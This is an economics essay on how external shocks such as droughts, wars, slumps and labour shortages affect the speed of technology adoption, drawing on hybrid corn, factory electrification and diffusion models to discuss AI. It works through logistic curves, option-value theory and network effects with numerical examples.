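# External Shocks and the Speed of Technology Adoption: What the Evidence Suggests for AI

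## What it means for a technology to spread, and what counts as a shock

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology through a population of people or organisations over time. It is often slow. For example, factories were still converting from steam to electric power decades after good electric motors went on sale. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the subject because AI systems have improved very quickly since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. It is unclear whether organisations will adopt AI about as fast as its abilities grow, or whether much of what it can do will go unused until an outside event (a war, a pandemic, a labour shortage, a recession) forces people to change how they work. Any forecast of when AI will have a transformative impact, meaning an effect on the economy or society comparable to that of the industrial revolution, depends on which of these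 happens.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI adoption is growing rapidly among American consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and the effect on national productivity still looks small. They expect larger effects later, partly because AI looks like a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them "capability overhang". The term is useful, but OpenAI sells the product, so it has a reason to think the unused value is large.

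### Five dates

Arguments about how fast a technology spread often go wrong because the two sides date different events. They could be dating at least five: invention, practical usability, first adoption, intensive use and measurable productivity gain. Hybrid corn, the case on which economists built much of the theory of diffusion, shows how far apart in time these events can be.

The plant breeder Donald Jones developed an affordable way to produce hybrid corn seed in 1917–18, according to *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch, 2008). Farmers could buy the seed from 1925. They planted it on about 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933 and on 96.3% by 1960.

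Hybrid seed beat ordinary corn in nearly every Iowa field trial from 1926 on, so its capability (what a technology can do when people set it up and use it well) was there early. But its average advantage before 1934 was about 9%, or something like four to six extra bushels an acre. The seed cost about $3 an acre, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed roughly nine extra bushels an acre to break even. On Sutch's account, the seed became worth buying only in 1936. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and its reaching a stated level of use. If hybrid seed became usable in 1936 and the stated level is that of 1960, the lag is 24 years. Counting from the first sale gives 35.

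The later dates are just as unclear. Most farmers who tried hybrids before 1936 planted only a small part of their land with them. National corn yields showed no trend until 1936 and then rose more than fivefold by the early 2000s, but hybrids needed synthetic fertiliser, denser planting and tractors to reach their potential. Such spending is called complementary investment, which covers the equipment, retraining, reorganisation, software or buildings that a technology requires before it pays off. Sutch also found that yields of wheat, cotton and several other crops began to rise sharply at about the same time, and attributes much of the rise to fertiliser, so hybrid seed was not the only cause of the gain in corn yields.

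Here, adoption means a person or organisation's decision to start using a technology, and intensity of use means how much of the adopter's work the technology then does. Statistics on diffusion mostly count adopters. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) points out that such a count treats a company the same way whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. For AI, the difference between adoption and intensity is large. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. How far AI has spread among these firms therefore depends on whether we measure first use or productivity gains.

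### The logistic curve

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, summarised the spread of the seed in each district with a logistic curve, an S-shape that economists have fitted to new technologies ever since:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(-b(t - t0)))

Here K is the ceiling, the share of the population that ends up using the technology. The midpoint t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and b is the speed. The curve is S-shaped because growth at any moment equals b × share × (1 − share/K). It is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to convert. (Learning from neighbours is only one possible reason for the shape. Differences between firms in what they stand to gain can produce it too.)

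Adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling when e^(-b(t - t0)) equals 9, which happens 2.2/b years before the midpoint, and reaches 90% the same number of years after it. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 4.4/b years, or 8.8 years if b is 0.5 and 17.6 if b is 0.25. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 2.4/b years, slightly longer than going from 10% to 50%, so a technology with a tiny share that has been "about to take off" for years may still be following the curve.

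Technologies spread at very different speeds. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, describes the economist Edwin Mansfield's study of twelve industrial innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. The time until half the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

The logistic curve fits counts of adopters well, but *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, found that diffusion stops looking logistic once the data include intensity of use. Adoption can also level off at a low level, even for a better product. The keyboard August Dvorak designed in 1932 has never caught on, although *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates it as much better to use than the standard one.

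### What a shock can do to the curve

An external shock is a sudden change in costs, needs or constraints that does not come from the technology itself. In corn farming, a drought is an external shock, but a better hybrid is not, because the hybrid is the technology. The release of a stronger AI model is likewise ordinary technical progress, even if it surprises people.

A shock can move the midpoint earlier, so that adoption that would have happened anyway happens sooner. This is called pull-forward. A shock can also raise the speed, raise the ceiling, or cause a temporary spike. It can also delay adoption, which people who see crises as good for adoption tend to leave out. Suppose a technology has a ceiling of 80%, a b of 0.25, and a midpoint in year 20, and a shock arrives in year 12, when about 10% of the population has adopted it.

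| Effect of the shock | Change to the curve | Year 14 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | none | 15% | 40% | 79% |
| Pull-forward | midpoint moves to year 17 | 26% | 54% | 80% |
| Higher speed | b doubles to 0.5 from year 12 | 22% | 70% | 80% |
| Higher ceiling | K rises to 100% | 18% | 50% | 99% |
| Spike that fades | 10 extra points at first, gone by year 16 | 25% | 40% | 79% |
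| Delay | no new adopters for three years | 10% | 26% | 79% |

Two years after the shock, adoption under pull-forward and under a fading spike differs by one percentage point, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. Observers of remote work in 2020 faced this problem. By year 20 the gap is 14 points. The two cases differ in persistence, the share of shock-driven adoption that remains after the shock has passed, which takes years to observe. By year 40 only the higher ceiling still makes much difference to adoption, so a shock can have a large effect on when an economic change happens and almost none on its eventual size.

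A second ambiguity is worse for young technologies. While adoption is far below the ceiling K, doubling K produces almost the same numbers as moving the midpoint earlier by 0.7/b years, or 1.4 years if b is 0.5. Researchers therefore cannot tell from early figures whether a shock has doubled the eventual market or only brought adoption forward by that amount.

Frank Bass's 1969 model, the other standard model of diffusion, shows more clearly how these effects are related. In each unit of time, a fraction p + qF of the remaining non-adopters adopts, where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already done so, p reflects people acting on their own initiative, and q reflects imitation. A later version multiplies the whole fraction by a factor x(t), which, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020), can represent outside shocks such as price changes and policy measures. If x equals 2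 for one year and then returns to 1, two years' worth of adoption happens in one, and adoption stays a year ahead of its old path permanently. If x equals 0 for a year, adoption falls a year behind its old path. A temporary rise in speed therefore produces pull-forward. Neither change affects the ceiling, which needs a separate extension of the model. Neither can produce a spike that fades, because nobody in the basic model gives the technology up, though Langrené and colleagues describe a variant in which people can.

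### Sorting shocks by what they change

To predict how an event will affect adoption, it helps to ask what the event changed for the person deciding whether to adopt, because "crisis" is too broad a category to predict the effect.

Some shocks change relative prices. Tractors went on sale in the United States around 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell fastest before 1920, yet few farmers bought one in those years. Stokey reports Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri's explanation that farm wages rose sharply from the mid-1930s to the end of the Second World War, which made a labour-saving machine worth buying. Tractor design also improved, so the case does not isolate the effect of relative prices. Early tractors could not work between rows of corn without crushing the crop, and a design that solved this problem emerged only by the 1930s.

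Other shocks impose a physical constraint. The drought of 1936 limited water, and in many parts of Iowa hybrid corn then yielded about twice as much as other corn. A shock can also change demand, as when a government at war orders more aircraft than its factories can build by their usual methods. It can take the form of rules that require or forbid the use of a technology. It can also change how much money is available. Investment typically rises in booms and falls in recessions, so a slump may take away the funds for a new technology just when saving labour or materials looks most attractive.

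One event can have several of these effects, and they can work in opposite directions. The Great Depression delayed the adoption of hybrid seed in Iowa by lowering the price of corn, which made a bigger harvest worth less, and by making farmers reluctant to experiment. The droughts of the same decade sped up adoption there.

### Why crisis stories mislead

The popular case that shocks speed up technology rests on a few successes. New Things Under the Sun's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes three of the best: vaccines and remote-work patents during COVID-19, energy efficiency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and American aircraft production in the Second World War. The article also notes that most pandemic trials of existing drugs against the virus failed, and that renewable energy took decades to displace much fossil fuel.

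Such a list overrepresents successes, because people remember a crisis and a technology together when the technology spread. It leaves out crises in which a technology was available but failed to spread, and without those we can't tell how often a crisis helps. Hybrid corn in 1933 is one example. The seed had been on sale for eight years and farmers were desperate, but almost no one planted it. People forget this failure only because hybrid corn succeeded later.

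Any crisis that falls near the midpoint of the curve will also look like the cause of rapid adoption, even if it had no effect. With b at 0.5 and a ceiling of 100%, adoption climbs from 27% to 73% in the four years around the midpoint with no outside help. This may partly explain the jump after the 1936 drought. Hybrids covered 0.7% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943. A logistic curve through those two points has a b of about 1 and gives a gain of about 17 percentage points in 1937, compared with an actual gain of 21. The drought may still have mattered, since any effect it had is already built into the slope of the curve, but the jump on its own is much weaker evidence than it looks. Sutch, who thinks the drought mattered, concedes that it is hard to separate from the government's publicity campaign for hybrid seed in the same year.

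One remedy is to start from a list of technologies instead of a list of crises. Mansfield did this with his twelve innovations, testing whether the phase of the business cycle when they were introduced affected how fast they spread. The estimate had the expected sign but was not statistically significant, and twelve cases are too few to settle much. A better remedy, when one is available, is a natural experiment, in which some people or places are more exposed to an event than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so comparing them reveals cause and effect.

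### Three positions

One view is that AI deployment will track capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject a strong form of this view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies. It holds that superintelligent systems will overcome whatever obstacles now keep AI capabilities from being used. A milder form assumes only that better systems take less effort to adopt. If either form is right, intensity of use should rise as models improve, even in places that have had no shock.

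Another view is that organisations leave usable technology alone while their existing methods are good enough, and adopt it when a shock makes those methods fail. This requires an overhang like the one OpenAI describes, though OpenAI does not predict that a crisis will trigger adoption. If this view is right, use should rise in steps, with larger steps where the shock was more severe, and most of the gain should persist.

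The remaining view is that deployment is slow because reorganisation is slow, whether or not a shock comes. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and executives' accounts lend it some support. Those who spoke to Peck (2026) for *AI's anti-change agents* said that most companies have paid for access to AI but have not yet worked out what to do next. If this view is right, adoption counts should rise early, productivity should rise late, and a shock should mainly cause a temporary spike.

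On both of the last two views, organisations are slow to change. The views differ on whether pressure can make reorganising faster or only make it start sooner.

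## Theory: why adopters wait, and when a shock changes the decision

A firm may have good reason not to adopt a useful technology yet. It may be waiting for better information, for others to adopt it, for a quiet period in which to reorganise, or for a rise in the price of whatever the technology saves. Or it may never have tried the technology. Economists have a theory for each of these cases, and the theories predict different effects from a shock.

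### The value of waiting

The textbook rule is to invest if the present value of the expected returns exceeds the cost. Suppose a technology costs 100 and yields either 20 or 5 a year for ever, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. The expected yield of 12.5 a year is therefore worth 125, which is 25 more than the cost, so under the textbook rule the firm should adopt now.

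Now suppose the firm will learn the true yield in a year even if it does nothing, perhaps by watching its competitors. It can then pay 100 for something worth 200 if the yield is 20, and not invest if the yield is 5. Waiting is therefore worth the average of 100 and 0, which is 50, or 45.5 after discounting for the year's delay. This is more than the 25 it would expect to gain by investing now, so the firm waits. It avoids a one-in-two chance of losing 50 and gives up only about 4.5 by getting the good outcome a year late.

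A shock can lead the firm to adopt now if it adds a large enough benefit that the firm would lose by waiting. For example, if the firm's shops had to close for a few months and the technology let it sell online, the firm would adopt now if this one-off benefit exceeded about 20.5. A subsidy of 21 that will still be on offer next year wouldn't change the decision, because it would make adopting now worth 46 and waiting worth 55.

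Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a similar case, a factory that costs $800. Building it immediately is worth $300, while waiting a year is worth $386. Waiting has this extra value only if the investor cannot recover the money and can postpone the decision. An investor who had to choose between now and never would build. An investor who could wait would also build immediately if the factory cost less than $642, because the first year's revenue lost by waiting would then outweigh the risk of a mistake.

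The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, study a project whose value V moves up and down at random, and which a firm can start at any time by paying a cost I. The firm should start when V reaches

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

where β depends on the interest rate, the income that the finished project would pay out, and how much V fluctuates. With an interest rate and a payout of 4% each, and fluctuations of 20% a year, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Fluctuations of 30% raise the threshold to about 2.8 times the cost. Doubling the payout to 8%, with fluctuations back at 20%, lowers it to about 1.4 times, because a firm that waits now gives up more income. A shock can therefore speed up adoption by making delay expensive, or slow it down by making the future harder to predict.

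For AI, the case for waiting depends largely on which costs a firm can recover. A firm has little reason to delay buying a subscription it can cancel next month, but more reason to delay retraining staff and rebuilding procedures around AI, because it can't recover that money. This might be part of why most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI while their executives spend so little time on it, though the survey doesn't test this explanation.

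Rapid technical progress is another reason to wait, even without uncertainty. Even if the firm in the example knew that the yield would be 12.5, it would wait if it expected the cost to fall by more than 2.5% over the year. A firm that expects next year's AI systems to need less reorganisation has the same reason to delay reorganising.

### Shocks that bring uncertainty

Besides any one-off benefit, a real crisis usually makes it harder to know what an investment will be worth. In the table, the average yield stays at 12.5 and only the gap between the two possible yields changes.

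| Possible yearly yields | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting | One-off benefit needed to adopt now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or 10 | 25 | 22.7 | none |
| 20 or 5 | 25 | 45.5 | 20.5 |
| 25 or 0 | 25 | 68.2 | 43.2 |

A crisis can make a technology more useful immediately and still delay its adoption. For example, a shock might offer a firm a benefit of 30 for adopting now. The firm adopts if the possible yields stay at 20 and 5, but if the shock also spreads them to 25 and 0, the firm needs a benefit of 43.2 and keeps waiting.

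The increase comes entirely from the worse bad outcome. Raising only the good yield, from 20 to 25, slightly lowers the benefit needed, to about 18. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) derives the general rule that investing now makes sense only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Reassurance about the worst case can therefore encourage adoption more than excitement about the best case. In the example, a guarantee that the yield will be at least 10 a year ends the wait without any crisis.

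Major shocks tend to raise uncertainty. Bloom (2009), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, looked at 17 jumps in American stock-market volatility since 1962, which followed events such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Volatility roughly doubled on average. In Bloom's model of firms, hiring and investment fall sharply for about four months after such a jump, then rebound and overshoot as firms catch up on what they had put off. Firms also respond much less to prices while uncertainty is high, so a subsidy offered in the first weeks of a crisis may achieve little.

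Four months is short compared with adoption lags that run to decades. But Bloom models investment and hiring in general, not new technology, and the rebound depends on uncertainty falling quickly. *Economic Uncertainty*, a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that most measures of uncertainty reached record highs during the COVID-19 pandemic and treats this as an obstacle to a rapid recovery.

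### Why adopters do not go back

Once the firm in the example has spent the 100, the money no longer affects its choices. If the yield turns out to be 5 a year, the firm has paid 100 for something worth 50, but it keeps the technology because 5 a year is better than nothing. Persistence is 100%, although half the firms would undo the decision if they could. High persistence after a shock is therefore weak evidence that the technology was worth adopting. If the possible yields are instead 25 and 0, half the firms end up with something useless, and even a small running cost will make them drop it.

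Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) covers the general case, in which a firm has one threshold for starting an activity and a lower one for stopping. If the technology in the example also cost 3 a year to run, a firm facing no uncertainty would adopt it if it brought in more than 13 a year, which covers the running cost plus 10% interest on the 100. The firm would abandon it only if the income fell below 3. Between 3 and 13, the firm keeps doing whatever it was doing before, so two identical firms can behave differently for years because a shock once pushed one of them over the upper threshold. Uncertainty moves the thresholds further apart, and Dixit finds that this effect matters even when the sunk cost is small.

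The same reasoning applies to bad shocks. In the model in *Vulnerable Technological Adoption* (Amador 2023), small shocks leave firms in a "band of inaction", while a large favourable shock leads to lasting adoption and a large unfavourable one to lasting abandonment. Amador finds this pattern in both directions in data on 15 technologies in 18 countries from 1890 to 2002, mainly among technologies with high upfront costs. This fits the theory of sunk costs. But firms in the model also benefit when other firms adopt, which makes the effects of large shocks last longer, so we can't tell from the pattern how much sunk costs contribute on their own.

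### Tipping points

Some technologies are worth more when more people use them. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives three examples: a telephone is more useful when there are more people to call, a popular computer attracts more software, and a common make of car is easier to get repaired. In the paper's model, a buyer is willing to pay r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer with no other users and v(y) is the extra value of a network of expected size y. Because buyers act on what they expect, a product that everyone expects to dominate can sell at a higher price and come to dominate as a result.

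Suppose a messaging service costs each user 4 a year in money and trouble, and gives a yearly benefit of 10 times the share of the town using it. Joining is worthwhile if the share exceeds 40%, which is the tipping point. In one town, 30% of people are enthusiasts who would use the service regardless. A temporary shock brings in another 15%, raising the share to 45%. The service is now worth 4.5 a year to everyone else, so the newcomers stay after the shock has passed, other people join, and the share climbs towards 100%. In another town, only 10% are enthusiasts. The same shock raises the share to 25%, so the service is worth only 2.5 a year to the newcomers and they leave once the shock is over.

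A shock of equal size in both towns has widened the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 90. A longer shock could have closed the gap: if the pressure added 15 points a year, it would need to last just over two years to push the second town past 40%. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) fitted a model of this kind to the spread of a payment app after India withdrew most of its banknotes in 2016. They estimate that a shock about half as severe at first, but lasting twice as long, would have led to around 20% more adoption in the long run.

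Their model also suggests a way to distinguish tipping from sunk costs. If sunk costs alone explain persistence, people who adopted during the shock keep using the technology, but the number of new adopters per month returns to normal. With network effects, that number stays higher after the shock ends because the larger network attracts more adopters.

Network effects do not always hold a technology back. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that an industry whose firms have identical preferences and full information will not get stuck with an inferior standard. The first firm switches because it knows the others will follow. Firms can get stuck when they are unsure what the others want. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), the first firms to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, which discourages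 switching. But people can also switch too readily, because they ignore the users they leave stranded on the old system. *Product Introduction with Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1992) likewise gives conditions under which a market rushes into a new technology.

Tipping also matters less when r is large. If the messaging service were worth more than 4 a year to someone with nobody to message, people would have no need to wait for others to join. A chatbot that drafts a letter is about as useful to its only user in town as to one of thousands, so tipping is probably not the main reason people use such tools lightly. It could matter more for AI agents that have to deal with other firms' systems, because the value of adopting an agent depends on whether those firms have prepared for it.

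### Learning by forced trial

Waiting for information makes sense only if the information will arrive. People often can't find out whether a new method is better without using it, and those whose present method is good enough may never try. A shock that takes away the old method forces them to try the new one.

Suppose that trying a new method wastes time worth 3, and that the method has a one-in-five chance of being better by 1 a year for ever, which is worth 10 today. The expected benefit of trying it is 2, less than the 3 lost, so a sensible person doesn't try. When a shock makes the old method unavailable, everyone has to try the new one. A fifth of them find it better and stay with it, and the rest go back as soon as they can. Persistence is only 20%, compared with 100% in the example of sunk costs, but here the people who stay are better off for staying.

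Whether the disruption helps overall depends on why people had not experimented before. With a one-in-five chance of success, the forced trial costs each person 3 and brings an average gain of 2, so people were right to avoid it. If the chance were two in five, the average gain would be 4, and people who still didn't try would be experimenting too little. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) found that a strike on the London Underground led some commuters to change their routes for good. They argue that the cost of searching alone is unlikely to explain why those commuters had been using worse routes.

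This mechanism works only if a better option exists, ignorance is what keeps people from using it, and the trial lasts long enough for them to see the benefit. A commuter can see the benefit of a new train route in one morning. But a technology that requires months of retraining may look worse than the old method throughout a short trial, so a forced trial could put people off it.

### Reorganising in a slump

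Reorganising takes time away from production, and that time is worth less when sales are poor. Philippe Aghion and Gilles Saint-Paul developed the argument in *Virtues of Bad Times* (1998). Suppose installing a new system stops a factory for four weeks and costs 15 in software and training, and the factory earns 30 more afterwards. In a boom the factory makes a profit of 10 a week, so reorganising costs 55 in total and doesn't pay. In a slump it makes 3 a week, so the total cost falls to 27 and reorganising pays.

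A slump encourages the firm to reorganise only if it reduces today's profits by more than it reduces the profits the firm expects later. If the slump persuades the firm that sales will be weak for years, the later gain in the example may drop to 25, and reorganising is no longer profitable. The firm also has to find the 15 while its income is low and banks are cautious, so of two firms with the same plans, only the one with savings could go ahead.

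This theory gives a partial answer to whether pressure makes reorganisation faster or only makes it start sooner. The installation takes four weeks in a slump just as it does in a boom, so the slump changes the starting date and nothing else. (Average technology can also improve in a recession without any firm adopting anything, if the firms with the oldest equipment close. Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour called this the "cleansing effect" of recessions in a 1994 paper. Data on whole industries can easily confuse it with adoption.)

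### Scarcity and substitutes

John Hicks suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation, and more recent versions of the theory are called directed technical change. The same incentive applies to adopting existing machines, which can happen much faster because the machines don't have to be invented first.

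Suppose a firm can buy a machine that costs 100 and saves labour worth 8 a year. At a 10% discount rate the savings are worth 80, so the firm does not buy it. If wages rise by half and the firm expects them to stay there, the machine saves 12 a year, worth 120, and the firm buys it. If the firm expects wages to return to their old level after two years, the savings are worth only about 87. The purchase pays only if the higher wage lasts at least eight years. A rise as long as the one that helped to sell American tractors would be enough, but a single season of scarce labour would not.

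Uncertainty about how long a scarcity will last can hold back investment more than a scarcity known to be short. Bernanke imagines a country that imports its energy and suddenly faces a cartel of exporters. Investors can buy energy-intensive equipment, buy energy-saving equipment, or wait. Energy-saving equipment is the better choice only if the cartel survives. Investment in both kinds can stop while people wait to find out, even though either kind seems to offer a better return than holding on to the money. A price shock that ought to favour energy-saving equipment can therefore stop people buying it.

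### Four conditions for a lasting effect

Taken together, the theories predict that a shock will speed up adoption durably when four things are true:

1. The technology already works. A shock can make people try something that is not ready, but it gives them little reason to keep it, and induced innovation may take years to fill the gap.
2. The shock acts on the actual bottleneck. Higher wages help if labour was too cheap to be worth saving, and do nothing for a network that lacks users. The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs has described how incompatible fax systems held back a technology invented in 1843 until the industry agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s.
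3. The shock lasts long enough for complementary investment. Adopters also have to expect it to last, because they must commit money before they know.
4. Adopters have money, or someone willing to lend it or give it to them.

Hybrid corn in 1933 shows that the first condition is not enough on its own.

How many of the four conditions a shock must meet depends on the technology. A free app that takes five minutes to install needs almost no complementary investment, so a brief shock may be enough, especially if the app is already close to its tipping point. Rebuilding a factory requires all four. Even a shock that meets all of them could fail to speed adoption because it raises uncertainty too much.

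The second condition is also easy to abuse, because one can always say after the fact that a successful shock addressed the real bottleneck and an unsuccessful one did not. That would make the condition true by definition. A fair test requires evidence about the bottleneck from before the shock, such as the reasons non-adopters gave or how prices compared with the benefits.

### What theory cannot settle

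The numbers in these examples are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the conclusions. We cannot learn from theory how large each effect is in practice or how often the right kind of shock occurs. In several cases, even the direction of the effect is unclear in theory. In a slump, firms lose less output when they divert time to adoption, but they also have less money to invest. Network effects can lead a market to adopt too late or too early. Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, but it can also make equipment more valuable if the owner can use it heavily when prices are good and leave it idle when they are bad.

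*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* describes the theoretical relationship between the two as ambiguous, but finds that uncertainty reduced investment in a panel of American manufacturing firms, as the theory of irreversible investment predicts. This finding concerns investment of all kinds. Investment in new technologies could respond more strongly, since firms know less about what those technologies will yield.

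Different theories can also fit the same facts. German technology investment fell and changed direction during the pandemic, which Arntz, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis*, consider compatible with both the value of waiting and directed technical change. The two theories lead to different forecasts. If firms were waiting for uncertainty to clear, much of the lost investment should return once it does, but there may be no backlog to make up if the crisis redirected their spending towards other needs.

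## How slowly technologies have spread: long-run records and the electric factory

Judging whether a shock sped up adoption requires knowing how long adoption normally takes. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used records of 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, put the average at 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a later World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, adds mobile networks, electric cars and renewable power, and estimates an average of 41 years.

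The lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, when almost nobody there uses it yet. Only about a quarter of Comin and Mestieri's estimates come from Western countries. So 42 years is roughly how long a major invention took to reach a fairly poor country, not how long an American company takes to adopt a technology it can already buy.

### How the estimates work

Comin and Mestieri rarely observe when a technology arrives in a country, so they infer it from the shape of the diffusion curve. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's use depends on national income, a steady trend, and the logarithm of years since arrival. That last term grows four times as fast five years after arrival as twenty years after. If growth in telephone use is still slowing noticeably in one country but has already settled in another, the first country must have started later. A later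 arrival shifts the curve to the right, while less intensive use, after allowing for income, shifts it down.

The method needs data from the years when the curve was still bending, and it assumes the bend is the same in every country. Comin and Mestieri discarded about 35% of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, and most of the implausible ones came from records that didn't cover the bend. When they let the bend differ between countries, the estimated lags changed little.

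| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years, Comin and Mestieri | Average lag in years, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
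| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

Newer technologies have mostly reached countries faster. In Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. A technology invented in 1983 took about 11 and 14 years, respectively.

Some of this shortening is probably an artefact of how the lags are measured. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country can have a recorded lag of more than 14 years, and countries that had not adopted by then drop out of the average. The lags also depend on the choice of invention date. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but they date electric cars from a General Motors prototype and solar power from a laboratory cell. If they had counted from when solar panels became cheap enough to compete, the 56-year lag would be much shorter. Similarly,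 AI's lag is decades long if we count from the first neural networks but very short if we count from ChatGPT.

### Arriving sooner, used less

The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, has widened. Comin and Mestieri's trend implies that once a technology invented in 1820 had arrived, non-Western countries used it about 55% as intensively as Western ones. For a technology invented in 1983, the figure is about 24%. In their model, slow arrival explains much of the income gap that opened between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains why it widened further in the twentieth. A technology can therefore reach nearly every country but have most of its economic effect in only a few.

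Fink and colleagues find a reversal for mobile networks, with developing countries at 135% of the level in advanced countries for 4G. But their measure counts everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so it is better evidence of where masts have been built than of how much people use the networks.

New technologies spread slowly even within one rich country. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) identified phrases associated with new technologies in patents, earnings calls and job advertisements, then tracked where employers were hiring for the related jobs. More than half of the most economically important technologies came from two places, Silicon Valley and the north-east coast. Hiring took around 50 years to disperse fully across the United States. The early jobs required unusually skilled people, and the average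 skill level fell as the technology matured.

None of this evidence tests whether shocks matter. Comin and Mestieri assign each country a single lag per technology, so the effect of a war or slump that changed the number of users for a few years would end up in the error term. The averages are also a weak guide to any one technology. Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies explain about 58% of the variation in lags, roughly twice as much as differences between countries. Learning what happens during the delay, and whether an outside event can end it, requires a close look at a single case.

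### From line shafts to unit drive

The case economists cite most often is the switch from steam to electricity in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs it from the engineering papers and trade journals of the time.

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, which took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a single breakdown could stop every machine in a room.

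Factories probably began to drive machinery with electric motors in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower went on sale in 1885. Owners mostly put the motor where the engine had been. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The motor let the mill use power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing on the factory floor changed.

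During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. A department could switch off when idle, or work late without turning the shafts in the rest of the building. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. The fuel saving therefore came to less than 1% of total cost, which was a weak reason to convert.

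Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load. The return came from everywhere else in the factory. Owners could place machines in the order in which the work passed through them. Cranes could travel where the belts had been. Lighting improved, oil and dust no longer flew about, and a firm could add a new department without rehanging anything. F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. (These were reports from adopters at technical meetings, so I would expect the typical gain to have been smaller.)

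Factory buildings could change too. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafting, so firms could build light single-storey factories where materials moved in a line from one end to the other.

### Why it took until the 1920s

By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools, yet it became the most common method only after the First World War, partly because much of what it depended on did not exist yet. Toolmakers still designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but could not easily change speed. This limitation mattered less once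 factories began to buy more specialised machines.

Power supply was another obstacle. In 1909, 64% of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity they generated themselves, and many small firms could not afford a generating plant. By 1919, 57% of the capacity ran on electricity from utilities. Steam turbines and larger networks had lowered the utilities' costs. According to David and Wright, the shift gained momentum in 1914–17, when the price of utility power fell substantially in real terms.

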